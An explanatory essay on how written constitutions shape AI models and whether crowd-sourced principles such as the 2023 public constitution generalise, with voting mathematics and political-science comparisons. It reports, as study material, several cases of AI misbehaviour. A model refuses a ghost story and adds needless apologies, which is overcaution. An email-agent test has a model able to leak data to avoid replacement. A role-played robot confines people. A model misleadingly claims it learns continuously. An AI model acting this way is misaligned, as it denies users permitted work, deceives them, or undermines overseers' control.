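# Whether crowd-written rules for an AI can generalise to new situations

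## How written rules reach an AI system's behaviour, and four meanings of "generalise"

Some companies that build AI systems write down, in ordinary language, how they want those systems to behave, and then use the document in training. Such a document is a constitution, a list or essay of principles for training or judging an AI system. Anthropic uses that word for the text behind its Claude models, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own text a Model Spec. A single instruction in a constitution, such as "choose the response that is most respectful", is a principle. In a few experiments, members of the public supplied the principles or judged them. Whoever writes the principles has certain situations in mind, but the system then meets many others. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI models share this difficulty, since both must decide new cases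 from language that somebody else wrote earlier.

The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that compute which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of writing, where it learns statistical patterns. In Caputo's example, a model given "Once upon a" will probably continue with "time". Pretraining gives the model general abilities but doesn't specifically train it to avoid harm, so it may well continue a request for a methamphetamine recipe with the recipe. Developers therefore train the model further on narrower data, which they call fine-tuning. Some of this is demonstration data, which consists of examples of the wanted behaviour. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are traditionally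 based on tens of thousands of comparisons by paid human raters, too many for anyone to read through and summarise, whereas people can read and argue about a page of principles.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Constitutional AI replaces many of those human comparisons with a model's own judgments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues built it in two stages (*Constitutional AI*, 2022).

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would go along with most requests, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written about a quarter of these and a model the rest. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app. The researchers then asked the model to criticise its answer according to a principle, and it replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they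 asked it to rewrite the answer to address the criticism, and the new version advised against the hacking. They repeated this process four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

In the wifi example, the request for criticism lists harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous and illegal content, but does not mention privacy. The model still gave privacy as a reason for calling the answer harmful, so even here the result depended on how the model interpreted the broad word "harmful".

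In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and one principle, again drawn at random from 16, and had to choose between the answers. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each choice, which distinguished narrow preferences from strong ones. They used these probabilities and human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores any answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant towards higher-scoring answers.

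In the end, a score that condenses one model's readings of 16 principles, on prompts that somebody chose, shapes the assistant. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the procedure never explicitly checks whether a principle applies to the situation at hand. The method did work as its inventors intended. Crowdworkers who held new conversations with the assistants judged the constitutional one less harmful than assistants trained on human ratings of harm. But those conversations resembled the training prompts, so the result is decent evidence that the principles carry over to new requests of a familiar sort and weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

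Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a detailed account of Claude's intended character, Fortune (2026) reported. The new text is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, and Anthropic uses it in both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning.

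Developers can also use written rules to shape a model's behaviour in two other ways. In deliberative alignment, they train the model to identify the written policies relevant to a request and reason over them before it answers, using examples that contain the reasoning as well as the reply (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026). In midtraining, which comes after pretraining and before any demonstrations, they train the model on documents about the rules. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) explains that demonstrations leave open which lesson the model should draw. For example, transcripts in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie could reflect a preference for cheap things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. Documents that explain the reason for the preference can make the model more likely to learn one of these lessons,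 although OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a different set of documents.

### Who writes the rules

At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff write the rules. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's present constitution and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models, according to *Claude's Constitution*. At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. The company says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and that developers and users direct the model within them (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core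 Values*, 2026).

Companies mostly consult the public on drafts that already exist. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of prompts, but they never reviewed the Spec itself. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by the Spec and found agreement about 80 per cent of the time. It turned some of the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and dropped the rest. Anthropic has held conversations with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it hopes they might inform the constitution. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that the word "constitution" risks obscuring who holds the power. The main exception to company drafting is a 2023 experiment in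 which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on the statements that became a constitution of 75 principles.

### Four questions inside one

Saying that the rules generalise can mean four things: the text determines the answer in a new case, different readers reach the same answer, the trained model acts on that answer, or the people who wrote the rules would endorse the result. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and one example is enough to distinguish them.

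Suppose the people writing a chatbot's constitution include the principle "respect privacy", picturing a stranger who asks for somebody's home address. Later the developer connects the model to users' email. A user about to go on leave asks it to read last month's messages and write a handover note for the colleague covering for her. In one message a teammate mentions that he will miss two Fridays in June because of chemotherapy. Should the note include the dates, the reason, both or neither?

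The two words of the principle do not settle this case. The user may read her own mail, and her colleague needs the dates, but the teammate told her about his illness and had no say in what an assistant would do with the information. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, wrote that anyone who tries to regulate the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The chatbot's authors had both, since they did not know that the model would one day read inboxes and had never decided how to weigh a third party's confidence against a smooth handover. When rules do not settle a case, whoever applies them has discretion, the freedom to decide it. Hart thought that courts in this position must balance competing interests. In Constitutional AI, the discretion falls to the models that criticise and compare answers during training, and after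 that to the assistant.

Readers may use that discretion differently. On a narrow reading, respecting privacy means keeping information from outsiders, and a colleague on the same team is not an outsider, so the chemotherapy can be mentioned. On a broad reading, it means using information only for the purpose for which its owner shared it, so the chemotherapy should be left out. He and colleagues give the similar example of "minimize harm". A model could interpret this as covering only physical harm or as including emotional and reputational harm, and could switch between the two unpredictably. OpenAI likewise conceded that, because the Spec is underspecified, the results of its ranking exercise depend in part on which model interprets it. Readers can also agree where the text leaves the matter open. Ten considerate office workers would probably all give the dates and omit the illness, but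 they would be relying on ordinary tact, with little help from the principle.

Whether a trained model acts on the right answer has to be tested. A model may say in a chat that a handover note shouldn't mention a teammate's cancer, then include the diagnosis anyway when it is forty messages into the task. One reason OpenAI gives for its models departing from the Spec is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in situations that differ from training. Bai and colleagues saw a mild version of this, in which assistants they had trained for too long added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. Li and colleagues test a much harsher version, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns from context that it may soon be replaced and has the opportunity to leak proprietary data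 to prevent this. Its training on good behaviour had consisted of short conversations without tools or an inbox. Mistakes are also more serious in this setting, because a poor chat reply can be corrected in the next line, while sending an email is difficult or impossible to undo, as OpenAI (2025) noted in an earlier version of the Spec.

The remaining check is whether the people who wrote the rule would accept how it was applied. Most people who favoured "respect privacy" would presumably be content if the note gave the dates and left out the reason, but hardly any would be if the assistant refused to open the inbox because every message contains somebody else's words. The only way to be sure is to ask them, which is harder when the rules come from a crowd. OpenAI's researchers could get what they called the "gold-standard intended interpretation" from colleagues during internal review, though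 not for the hundreds of thousands of rankings they had to produce. A crowd disperses once it has voted. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to its participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Constitutional AI also leaves no equivalent of the committee reports and debates that courts consult, as He and colleagues observe. And a thousand people who approved the same two words may have pictured different cases, so there may be no single intention to recover. Company staff can also disagree about a text, but they can keep discussing it until they settle the wording.

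### Vagueness, conflict and gaps

When the text fails to settle a case properly, the fault can be of three kinds, and the inbox supplies an example of each.

Vagueness means that a rule's wording leaves open whether the rule covers a case. For example, "do not pass on private information" does not settle whether a mobile number at the foot of a work email is private. The sender includes it in every message, perhaps to hundreds of people, but would not want it posted online. No other rule conflicts with this one, and the people who wrote it may well have thought about phone numbers. The uncertainty comes from the word "private", and a definition would resolve it.

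A conflict arises when two rules both apply and no response satisfies both. Suppose the constitution contains "answer the user's questions fully" and "never disclose another person's medical information", and the covering colleague, now using the assistant, asks why the teammate is away on Fridays. A full answer would disclose medical information, so the assistant must break one rule or the other. Both rules are already clear, so sharper definitions would not help, but ranking the rules would. Conflicts are hard to avoid in any document that asks for several good things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, remarks that few people would disagree with any of the five values in the October revision, which include minimising harm and being honest, and that these values frequently conflict.

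A gap is a case the rules' writers did not foresee, where the rules give either no answer or one that nobody intended. Suppose a rule reads "never repeat a named person's travel plans or address", which makes sense for a chatbot that talks to strangers. A user asks her email assistant when her sister's flight lands, which her sister had emailed her so that she could meet it. The rule clearly applies and no other rule competes with it, so the assistant must refuse, which is absurd. The writers were thinking of stalkers. Defining the terms more precisely would only make the refusal more certain. The October 2026 Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that purely literal obedience fails people "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". The same passage also warns against the opposite error, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, so OpenAI does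 not regard unlimited discretion as the solution.

Much of the technical work on these problems measures consistency, meaning whether different models, or one model on different occasions, reach the same verdict. Consistency matters because people cannot rely on a rule whose application changes from day to day. It is also comparatively easy to test, because a researcher needs only a set of cases and a panel of models and doesn't have to find the people who wrote the rule. But a rule can be applied consistently and still wrongly, as it is by the assistant that always refuses to read out the sister's flight time.

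He and colleagues describe a stranger case. They had GPT-4 play a robot that operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm a human or allow harm through inaction, and that rank this duty above obeying orders. The robot had heard from a passenger that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this stepped in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety, and released them only later, when it reasoned that further confinement might do more harm than good. In putting the couple's protection above their orders, the model followed the ranking in the laws. Models that all did the same would score perfectly for consistency. Rewriting the First Law so that every model interpreted it the same way could even make things worse, if the shared interpretation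 led them all to lock people in.

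## The 2023 public constitution: what a thousand Americans wrote and what was tested

In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment in public drafting with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works to give the public a say in AI, and then used Constitutional AI to train a model on the resulting 75 principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. They wanted a model whose "actual behavior is consistent with a public's preferences for its behavior", but had no direct way to measure that consistency. The experiment therefore shows in detail how a crowd's wishes become a text, but gives only indirect evidence on whether a model applies the text properly in new situations.

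### Who took part and what they wrote

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because of limits in the company's tracking tools. To qualify, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this screen because pilots without it had produced confused and off-topic submissions. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the average adult.

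The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They did not debate with each other. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. (Both published accounts give an average of 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per submitted statement.)

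The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to show the first participants what a suitable statement looked like. They based seven on Anthropic's existing constitution and made up the rest, some of them deliberately contentious, such as one on prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the earliest voters would have seen many of them, but the finished constitution gives some reason to doubt this. At least eight of its 75 principles repeat a seed almost word for word, including those on threats, torture and being as helpful as possible, and five of those eight seeds came from Anthropic's document. Participants did vote for these statements, and might well have proposed them unprompted. Still, some of the roughly 50 per cent overlap that Huang and colleagues find between the public constitution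 and Anthropic's is Anthropic's own wording, introduced through the seeds.

CIP moderated the submissions using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and requests that training could not fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. It rewrote others, for example expanding "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the original number. The average participant had voted on roughly one in seven of them.

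### How a statement passed

A simple majority vote would have let a large group of like-minded people outvote a small one. To prevent this, the researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a measure that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) set out in *Polis*. The software places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike sit close together. It then looks for clusters, trying every number from two to five and keeping the one that separates people best. In this experiment there were two opinion groups. The score of a statement $s$ is

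$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

where $G$ is the set of opinion groups and $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. The estimate is the number of people in the group who agreed, plus one, divided by the number who voted, plus two. The additions stop a handful of early votes from producing an extreme score, and hardly matter once a group has cast a hundred.

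With two groups, a statement's score is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers' cutoff was 0.723. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and narrowly fails. If 86 per cent of each group agree, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and meets the cutoff, though its average support is only one point higher. Group size does not enter the formula, so a statement with 99 per cent agreement in a large group and 50 per cent in a tiny one scores about 0.5 and falls well short. Passing on a statement counts as a vote without agreement, so confusing people lowers a statement's score much as annoying them does. The agreement needed to meet the cutoff also depends on the number of groups. If support is equal across groups, each needs about 85 per cent agreement when there are two groups and about 90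 per cent when there are three.

Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues also calculated how divided people were on each statement, by taking one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85 per cent agreed, 10 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. The researchers see this as a sign of common ground that might cross partisan lines.

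The procedure dropped the statements that split the groups, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution does, however, contain a principle favouring "the common good between humans" and another favouring respect for "human autonomy". The participants liked both values but disagreed about which should come first. Because the constitution doesn't rank them, it gives a model no guidance when they conflict.

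### From statements to principles

The researchers broke Anthropic's constitution into separate ideas, counted 95, and went down the ranked list of public statements until they had 95 ideas there too. They wanted the new text to resemble one they already knew how to train on. The resulting cutoff for public support, 0.723, therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution rather than on a judgment about how much support was enough. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public one would have included less popular statements.

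Three researchers then merged similar statements. Ten statements about objectivity became four, and thirteen about honesty and accuracy became eight. Merging changed how much each idea counted, because Constitutional AI draws principles at random, and a subject with eight principles comes up far more often in training than a subject with one. The team wrote in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post announcing the results, that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and it was unsure whether it had made the right trade-off.

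Finally, the researchers changed the grammar. Participants had voted on sentences of the form "The AI should not do X", but the feedback model has to compare two answers, so each statement was reworded to begin "Choose the response that". For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers tried to change as little as possible. They had also considered quoting each public statement unaltered inside a fixed template, but kept the style they knew worked.

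Even a faithful rewording of this kind changes what a rule requires. "The AI should not lie" appears to have become a preference for the response that is "as truthful as possible". An answer containing one lie satisfies that principle if the alternative contains two. Superlatives also set no threshold. Someone who says an AI should not be scary may be thinking of a chatbot that makes threats, but choosing the "least scary" response means choosing the milder of any two answers, even when the user has asked to be frightened.

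The participants never voted on the merged and reworded list. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to select principles and test whether models follow them, left the public constitution out of its pool of principles because researchers had created it by modifying what the crowd submitted. The study used some of the crowd's original statements instead.

The full list is in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Some of the principles are easy to apply. One favours the response that "asks for additional clarification from the user" if the question is unclear, and another the response "least likely to be used for scams". Others offer almost no guidance, such as "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" and "has the most good qualities". One prefers the response that is "more convenient", without specifying for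 whom.

"Choose the response that least invades privacy" falls somewhere in between, and it leaves the handover note case as open as "respect privacy" did. Under Anthropic's own constitution, the preferred response is the one with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". This clearly counts against mentioning the illness, but read literally it also counts against giving the two dates the colleague needs.

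Overall, the public's list puts more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

### Two models and their scores

The researchers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, which was Anthropic's smaller product at the time. One learned from the public constitution and the other from Anthropic's 58 principles. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

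Early versions of both models were irritating. When a user typed "hey", one apologised for its previous inappropriate and harmful responses. The team traced this to the preference model, which was rewarding harmlessness much more than helpfulness, and reduced the weight on the harmlessness data until human evaluators found the balance acceptable. The finished models' level of caution therefore depended a good deal on this weight, which appears in neither constitution and which no participant had voted on.

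Huang and colleagues compared the two models with each other and, as a check on the training, with the commercial Claude Instant 1.2:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
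| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The knowledge and mathematics scores are practically equal, so training on the public's rules did not damage the model's general abilities. An Elo rating, best known from chess, summarises who wins in a series of pairings. Here, paid raters talked to two models at once and picked the reply they preferred, 500 times for each pair of models. Claude Instant 1.2's rating was fixed at zero.

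The paper is inconsistent about the last row. The table labels it "Harmfulness", which would make 22 a bad score for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. The text describes the same numbers as harmlessness, reports that the gap is barely statistically significant, and concludes that people found Anthropic's version slightly more "helpful". Harmlessness is the more likely reading, since a higher Elo rating means that raters chose a model's replies more often. The blog post reports no significant difference. The gap is small in any case, because a lead of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

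A clearer difference appeared on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For example, a question might mention a young man and an old man and ask which of them is forgetful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, which included age, race, religion and disability. Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small". It was especially large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain this. If so, a principle about being understanding and accessible to disabled people generalised to a kind of question that the people who wrote it had probably never pictured.

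A general tendency to hold back could also explain the model's lower bias score, without any special sensitivity to disability. The right answer to the bias test's questions is usually that one can't tell, and the same model was also more inclined to decline questions of opinion. The researchers compared only one finished model per constitution, so it is also hard to know how much the scores would vary between two training runs on the same text. According to *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic nevertheless added a principle on disability from the public process to the constitution of its 2024 models, and it credits the addition with reducing stereotype bias.

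On OpinionQA, a set of questions from US opinion surveys, both models' answers resembled those of liberals more than those of conservatives, and the choice of constitution did not measurably change this. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals. They think the principles on impartiality probably caused the refusals, even though participants had asked for balanced information reflecting all sides.

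Based on the lower bias and otherwise equal performance, CIP concluded, "We'd call this a success!" The project did show that the process can produce a working model, but none of these scores measures whether the model follows the 75 principles.

### The answers behind the scores

The closest evidence on that question is a set of sample conversations. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts meant to draw different answers from the two models. The paper prints some of the pairs of answers but gives no counts for each kind of answer, so the pairs only illustrate what can happen.

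When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model replied that it was not and explained the evidence at length. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution said that it had no view on such controversial claims. Both constitutions contain a principle against endorsing conspiracy theories, so the difference probably comes from the other principles, which may affect how that one works in practice. Anthropic's list also includes an instruction to the feedback model to avoid responses implying that the assistant has opinions, while the public's list repeatedly favours facts and accuracy.

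However, the public model answered two similar questions differently. When asked whether climate change is real, it first responded that it does not make judgments about that, and only then reported the overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real. Both questions are factual and politically charged, and the same principles apply to both.

One prompt described the weather as "really squirbly today". The public model replied that it didn't know the word and asked the user to rephrase, as the principle on clarification recommends. No participant can have had "squirbly" in mind, so this is a success in a new case, but a modest one, because the principle is one of the most concrete on the list and the other model also replied that it had no definition of the word.

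Vaguer principles worked less well. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model apologised and refused to provide scary stories with graphic depictions of death or violence, while the other model began a tale about a girl alone in a house at night. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the principle "least scary". The refusal followed that principle, since it was less scary than a ghost story. But it seems unlikely that the people who voted for the statement wanted to ban ghost stories, although nobody checked with them afterwards.

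In another exchange, the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things. It answered "Absolutely!" and said that it was designed to continuously learn and improve, and that it became smarter the more data it saw. This answer fits well with the public constitution's principle favouring responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", but it is misleading and breaks several other principles about truth and accuracy. The other model correctly explained that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences.

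The researchers also asked each model whether it agreed with certain principles. One was to prefer the response least likely to give information "without high confidence in the validity of that information". The public model said that it agreed, and Huang and colleagues count this in its favour. But the model had picked up the principle's tone better than its content. In its next sentence, it warned that withholding or qualifying information because of lower confidence could limit transparency, which is close to the opposite of the principle.

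### Adherence, which nobody measured

The main omission is that Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model adhered to its principles, individually or as a whole. They acknowledge this and call for future work to do so. They also included each principle independently of the others and left the model to trade them off.

The researchers also used the same training prompts for both constitutions. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. For example, suppose the feedback model has to decide which of two refusals to explain lock-picking is more accessible to people with disabilities. Its choice will teach the assistant almost nothing about accessibility. If the public model then ignores a principle in a new situation, it may never have had a proper chance to learn that principle, so the failure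 is weak evidence about whether written rules generalise.

Kyrychenko and colleagues later measured adherence principle by principle, though for Anthropic's 58 principles and on a much smaller open model. They trained the model on the constitution, had it and the original version answer 300 prompts, and used another copy of the underlying model to judge which answer better fitted each principle. The trained model did better on standard safety tests. For example, its score for resisting misuse rose from 0.49 to 0.70. But averaged over all the principles, the judge preferred its answers only 45.5 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The trained model won 63 per cent of comparisons on non-aggression but only 26 per cent on friendliness. It tended to do better on principles about avoiding something than on broad positive ones.

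These prompts too came from a collection about harmful requests, where many principles hardly apply, and a small model was the judge, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The gap between the two kinds of test still shows that a model can improve on safety benchmarks after training on a constitution while moving away from much of what the constitution asks for. The public model's good bias scores therefore can't replace a test of whether it follows its constitution.

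Benchmarks can also miss differences between models. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares models trained on two constitutions that researchers derived by different methods, one of which was designed to capture people's reasons and values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the constitution based on reasons and values. The two models performed about equally on benchmarks, but the themes of their answers differed consistently, with one placing much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. The models tested in 2023 likewise had mostly similar scores but differed in conversation.

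A proper test would have given the public model situations absent from its training and asked the participants whether they approved of what it did. Huang and colleagues suggest the smaller improvement of showing people examples of a model's behaviour while they propose and vote on principles. CIP came to a similar view after helping three more communities write constitutions, which it describes in *Community Models*. One of these was a group of people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences. They knew that a therapist employed by a parole department may pass on what a client says, and they wanted an assistant that would always send people to a lawyer before a parole officer. That rule came from a specific danger, and it is fairly clear how a model should apply it. More often, CIP found, people began with abstract values. They easily agreed that an AI should "be fair" or "be respectful",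 but found it much harder to define how such an AI would behave.

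## Why people who agree on a principle disagree about its cases

Political scientists measured the gap between endorsing a value and applying it long before anyone wrote rules for chatbots. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested the common claim that a democracy needs its citizens to agree on fundamentals. They interviewed a random one per cent of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor in Michigan and Tallahassee in Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each of the five abstract statements in the survey, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy".

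Ten more statements applied the same ideas to particular cases, such as whether somebody may make a speech in the city against churches and religion, whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects, and whether people should stop a legally elected Communist mayor from taking office. None of the ten got the same answer from 90 per cent of voters, in either town or in the two combined. On six of them, between 25 and 75 per cent of voters in each town agreed, which is closer to an even split than to unanimity. Education helped, but 75.8 per cent of the more educated voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5 per cent in Tallahassee still wanted only taxpayers to vote in the referendum.

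Whether these voters contradicted themselves is debatable. Prothro and Grigg derive the "correct" answers by syllogism. For example, every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, so they should have a vote. But a voter may hold the general statement as a sound rule with exceptions, and Prothro and Grigg admit that good arguments may exist for the answers they mark as wrong. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputes the study's theory and evidence. The question matters little to someone writing rules, because either way a model that applied the five abstract statements to the letter would have given the answer most voters rejected in four of the ten cases in Ann Arbor and six of the ten in Tallahassee.

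People's answers about a hypothetical case can also differ from what they will accept in practice. In Tallahassee, 42 per cent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a few months earlier a Black candidate had campaigned for that office and no white residents had tried to obstruct him. Still, asking people about a case gets closer to what they will accept than asking them about a principle.

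A statement in the 2023 public constitution needed roughly 85 per cent agreement in each of two opinion groups. If the two towns had been those groups, all five abstract statements would have passed comfortably and at least six of the ten applied ones would have failed. A high threshold therefore probably favours abstract wording, which may partly explain why the crowd's constitution includes principles as empty as "most acceptable".

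### The case for agreeing on vague words

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended vague agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which describes how people who differ deeply can still reach agreement if they leave part of the question open. He focused mostly on judges, who may agree on which side should win a case but disagree on the theory that explains why. People writing constitutions often do the reverse, accepting a general principle of free speech or equality without settling what it means for hate speech or disability.

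People who would never sign a detailed text can sign a general one and live under it together. Nobody has to give up a deep conviction, and later readers, who know more, can work out the applications. The 2023 researchers left the common good and individual liberty unranked, which gave them a document that both opinion groups could support. If they had ranked the two values, they would have had to impose the answer on one of the groups.

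The strength of this defence depends on who fills in the details afterwards. When a legislature leaves the word "reasonable" undefined, a court hears two sides argue over a real dispute, gives its reasons in public, and can be overruled. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model settles the open question repeatedly during training, with nobody to argue the other side. The drafters of a treaty or statute also usually know what they have postponed, because they argued about it first. The 2023 participants voted alone on one another's statements and never debated them. Two people who agreed that an AI should be respectful had no way to discover that one meant polite and the other meant frank.

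### Consistent voters, inconsistent majorities

Even if every participant had a precise view and held it consistently, adding up their votes could still produce statements that contradict each other. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In the earlier example of the assistant writing a handover note, suppose three voters agree that it should leave out the teammate's illness if, and only if, the illness is private and private information must never be passed on. They vote as follows.

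| | The illness is private | Private information must never be passed on | Leave the illness out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter B | yes | no | no |
| Voter C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every voter reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This happens because a different pair of voters makes up the majority for each premise, and only A belongs to both.

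The result is starker in one of List and Pettit's own examples. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device is effective, and two think the loss of pay is bearable. But no employee believes all three, so they all reject the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each reason for it.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty is general. No voting procedure can simultaneously accept every combination of consistent votes, count all voters equally, decide every statement by the same rule from the votes on that statement alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments that includes whatever follows from it. A group must therefore give up at least one of these requirements. It can vote on the premises and accept the conclusion they lead to, which List and Pettit call the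 premise-driven approach, or vote directly on the conclusion.

The main experiments in public input to AI made this choice differently. In 2023 the crowd voted on principles, and a model worked out what they implied for each case. In OpenAI's 2025 survey people judged answers to particular prompts, and the company inferred the rules from those judgments. The same thousand people could take part in both without making a mistake and still produce two texts that conflict on the handover note.

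### How much protection a high threshold gives

The 2023 researchers required more than a simple majority, however. They kept statements whose group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' estimated shares of agreement, was at least 0.723. A higher threshold does help, and Dietrich and List (2007) proved in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* exactly how high it must be to make a contradiction impossible. The calculation below is a new application of their condition to the public constitution, and appears in neither their paper nor that of Huang and colleagues.

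If $k$ statements can't all be accepted consistently, a consistent voter agrees with at most $k-1$ of them. When every voter is consistent, the average share of agreement across the statements is therefore at most $(k-1)/k$. For three statements that limit is two thirds, which is more than half, so simple majorities can accept each of the three statements in the table above.

With two groups, the same limit applies inside each. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the shares of the two groups that agree with statement $i$. If every statement passes, then $a_i b_i \geq 0.723$ for each. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so $(a_i+b_i)/2$ is at least $\sqrt{0.723}$, or about 0.850. Averaging over all the statements gives

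$$0.850 \;\leq\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{a_i+b_i}{2} \;\leq\; \frac{k-1}{k}$$

and therefore $k \geq 1/(1-0.850) \approx 6.7$. A contradictory set in which every statement passes must have at least seven members. With six, the agreement in each group could average at most 0.833, so at least one of the statements would score no more than 0.69 and fail. A statement and its direct opposite could not both score above 0.25.

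So the threshold rules out small logical contradictions if several assumptions hold. One is that everybody votes on every statement, but the average participant in 2023 voted on about one in seven, so the people who approved a statement might be mostly different from those who approved its opposite. The limit would still hold approximately if each statement had reached a random sample of each group, but nothing ensured this. The calculation also applies to the statements people voted on, which the researchers later merged and reworded.

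A threshold can keep contradictions out of a text only if the voters are consistent too, and Prothro and Grigg's results make that doubtful. By their syllogism, nobody can consistently accept both an equal chance for every citizen to influence policy and a referendum open only to taxpayers. If everyone had been consistent in that sense, average agreement with the two statements could not have exceeded 50 per cent. But about 95 per cent or more accepted equal influence and a majority in each town accepted the restriction, so the average was above 70 per cent and some people must have accepted both.

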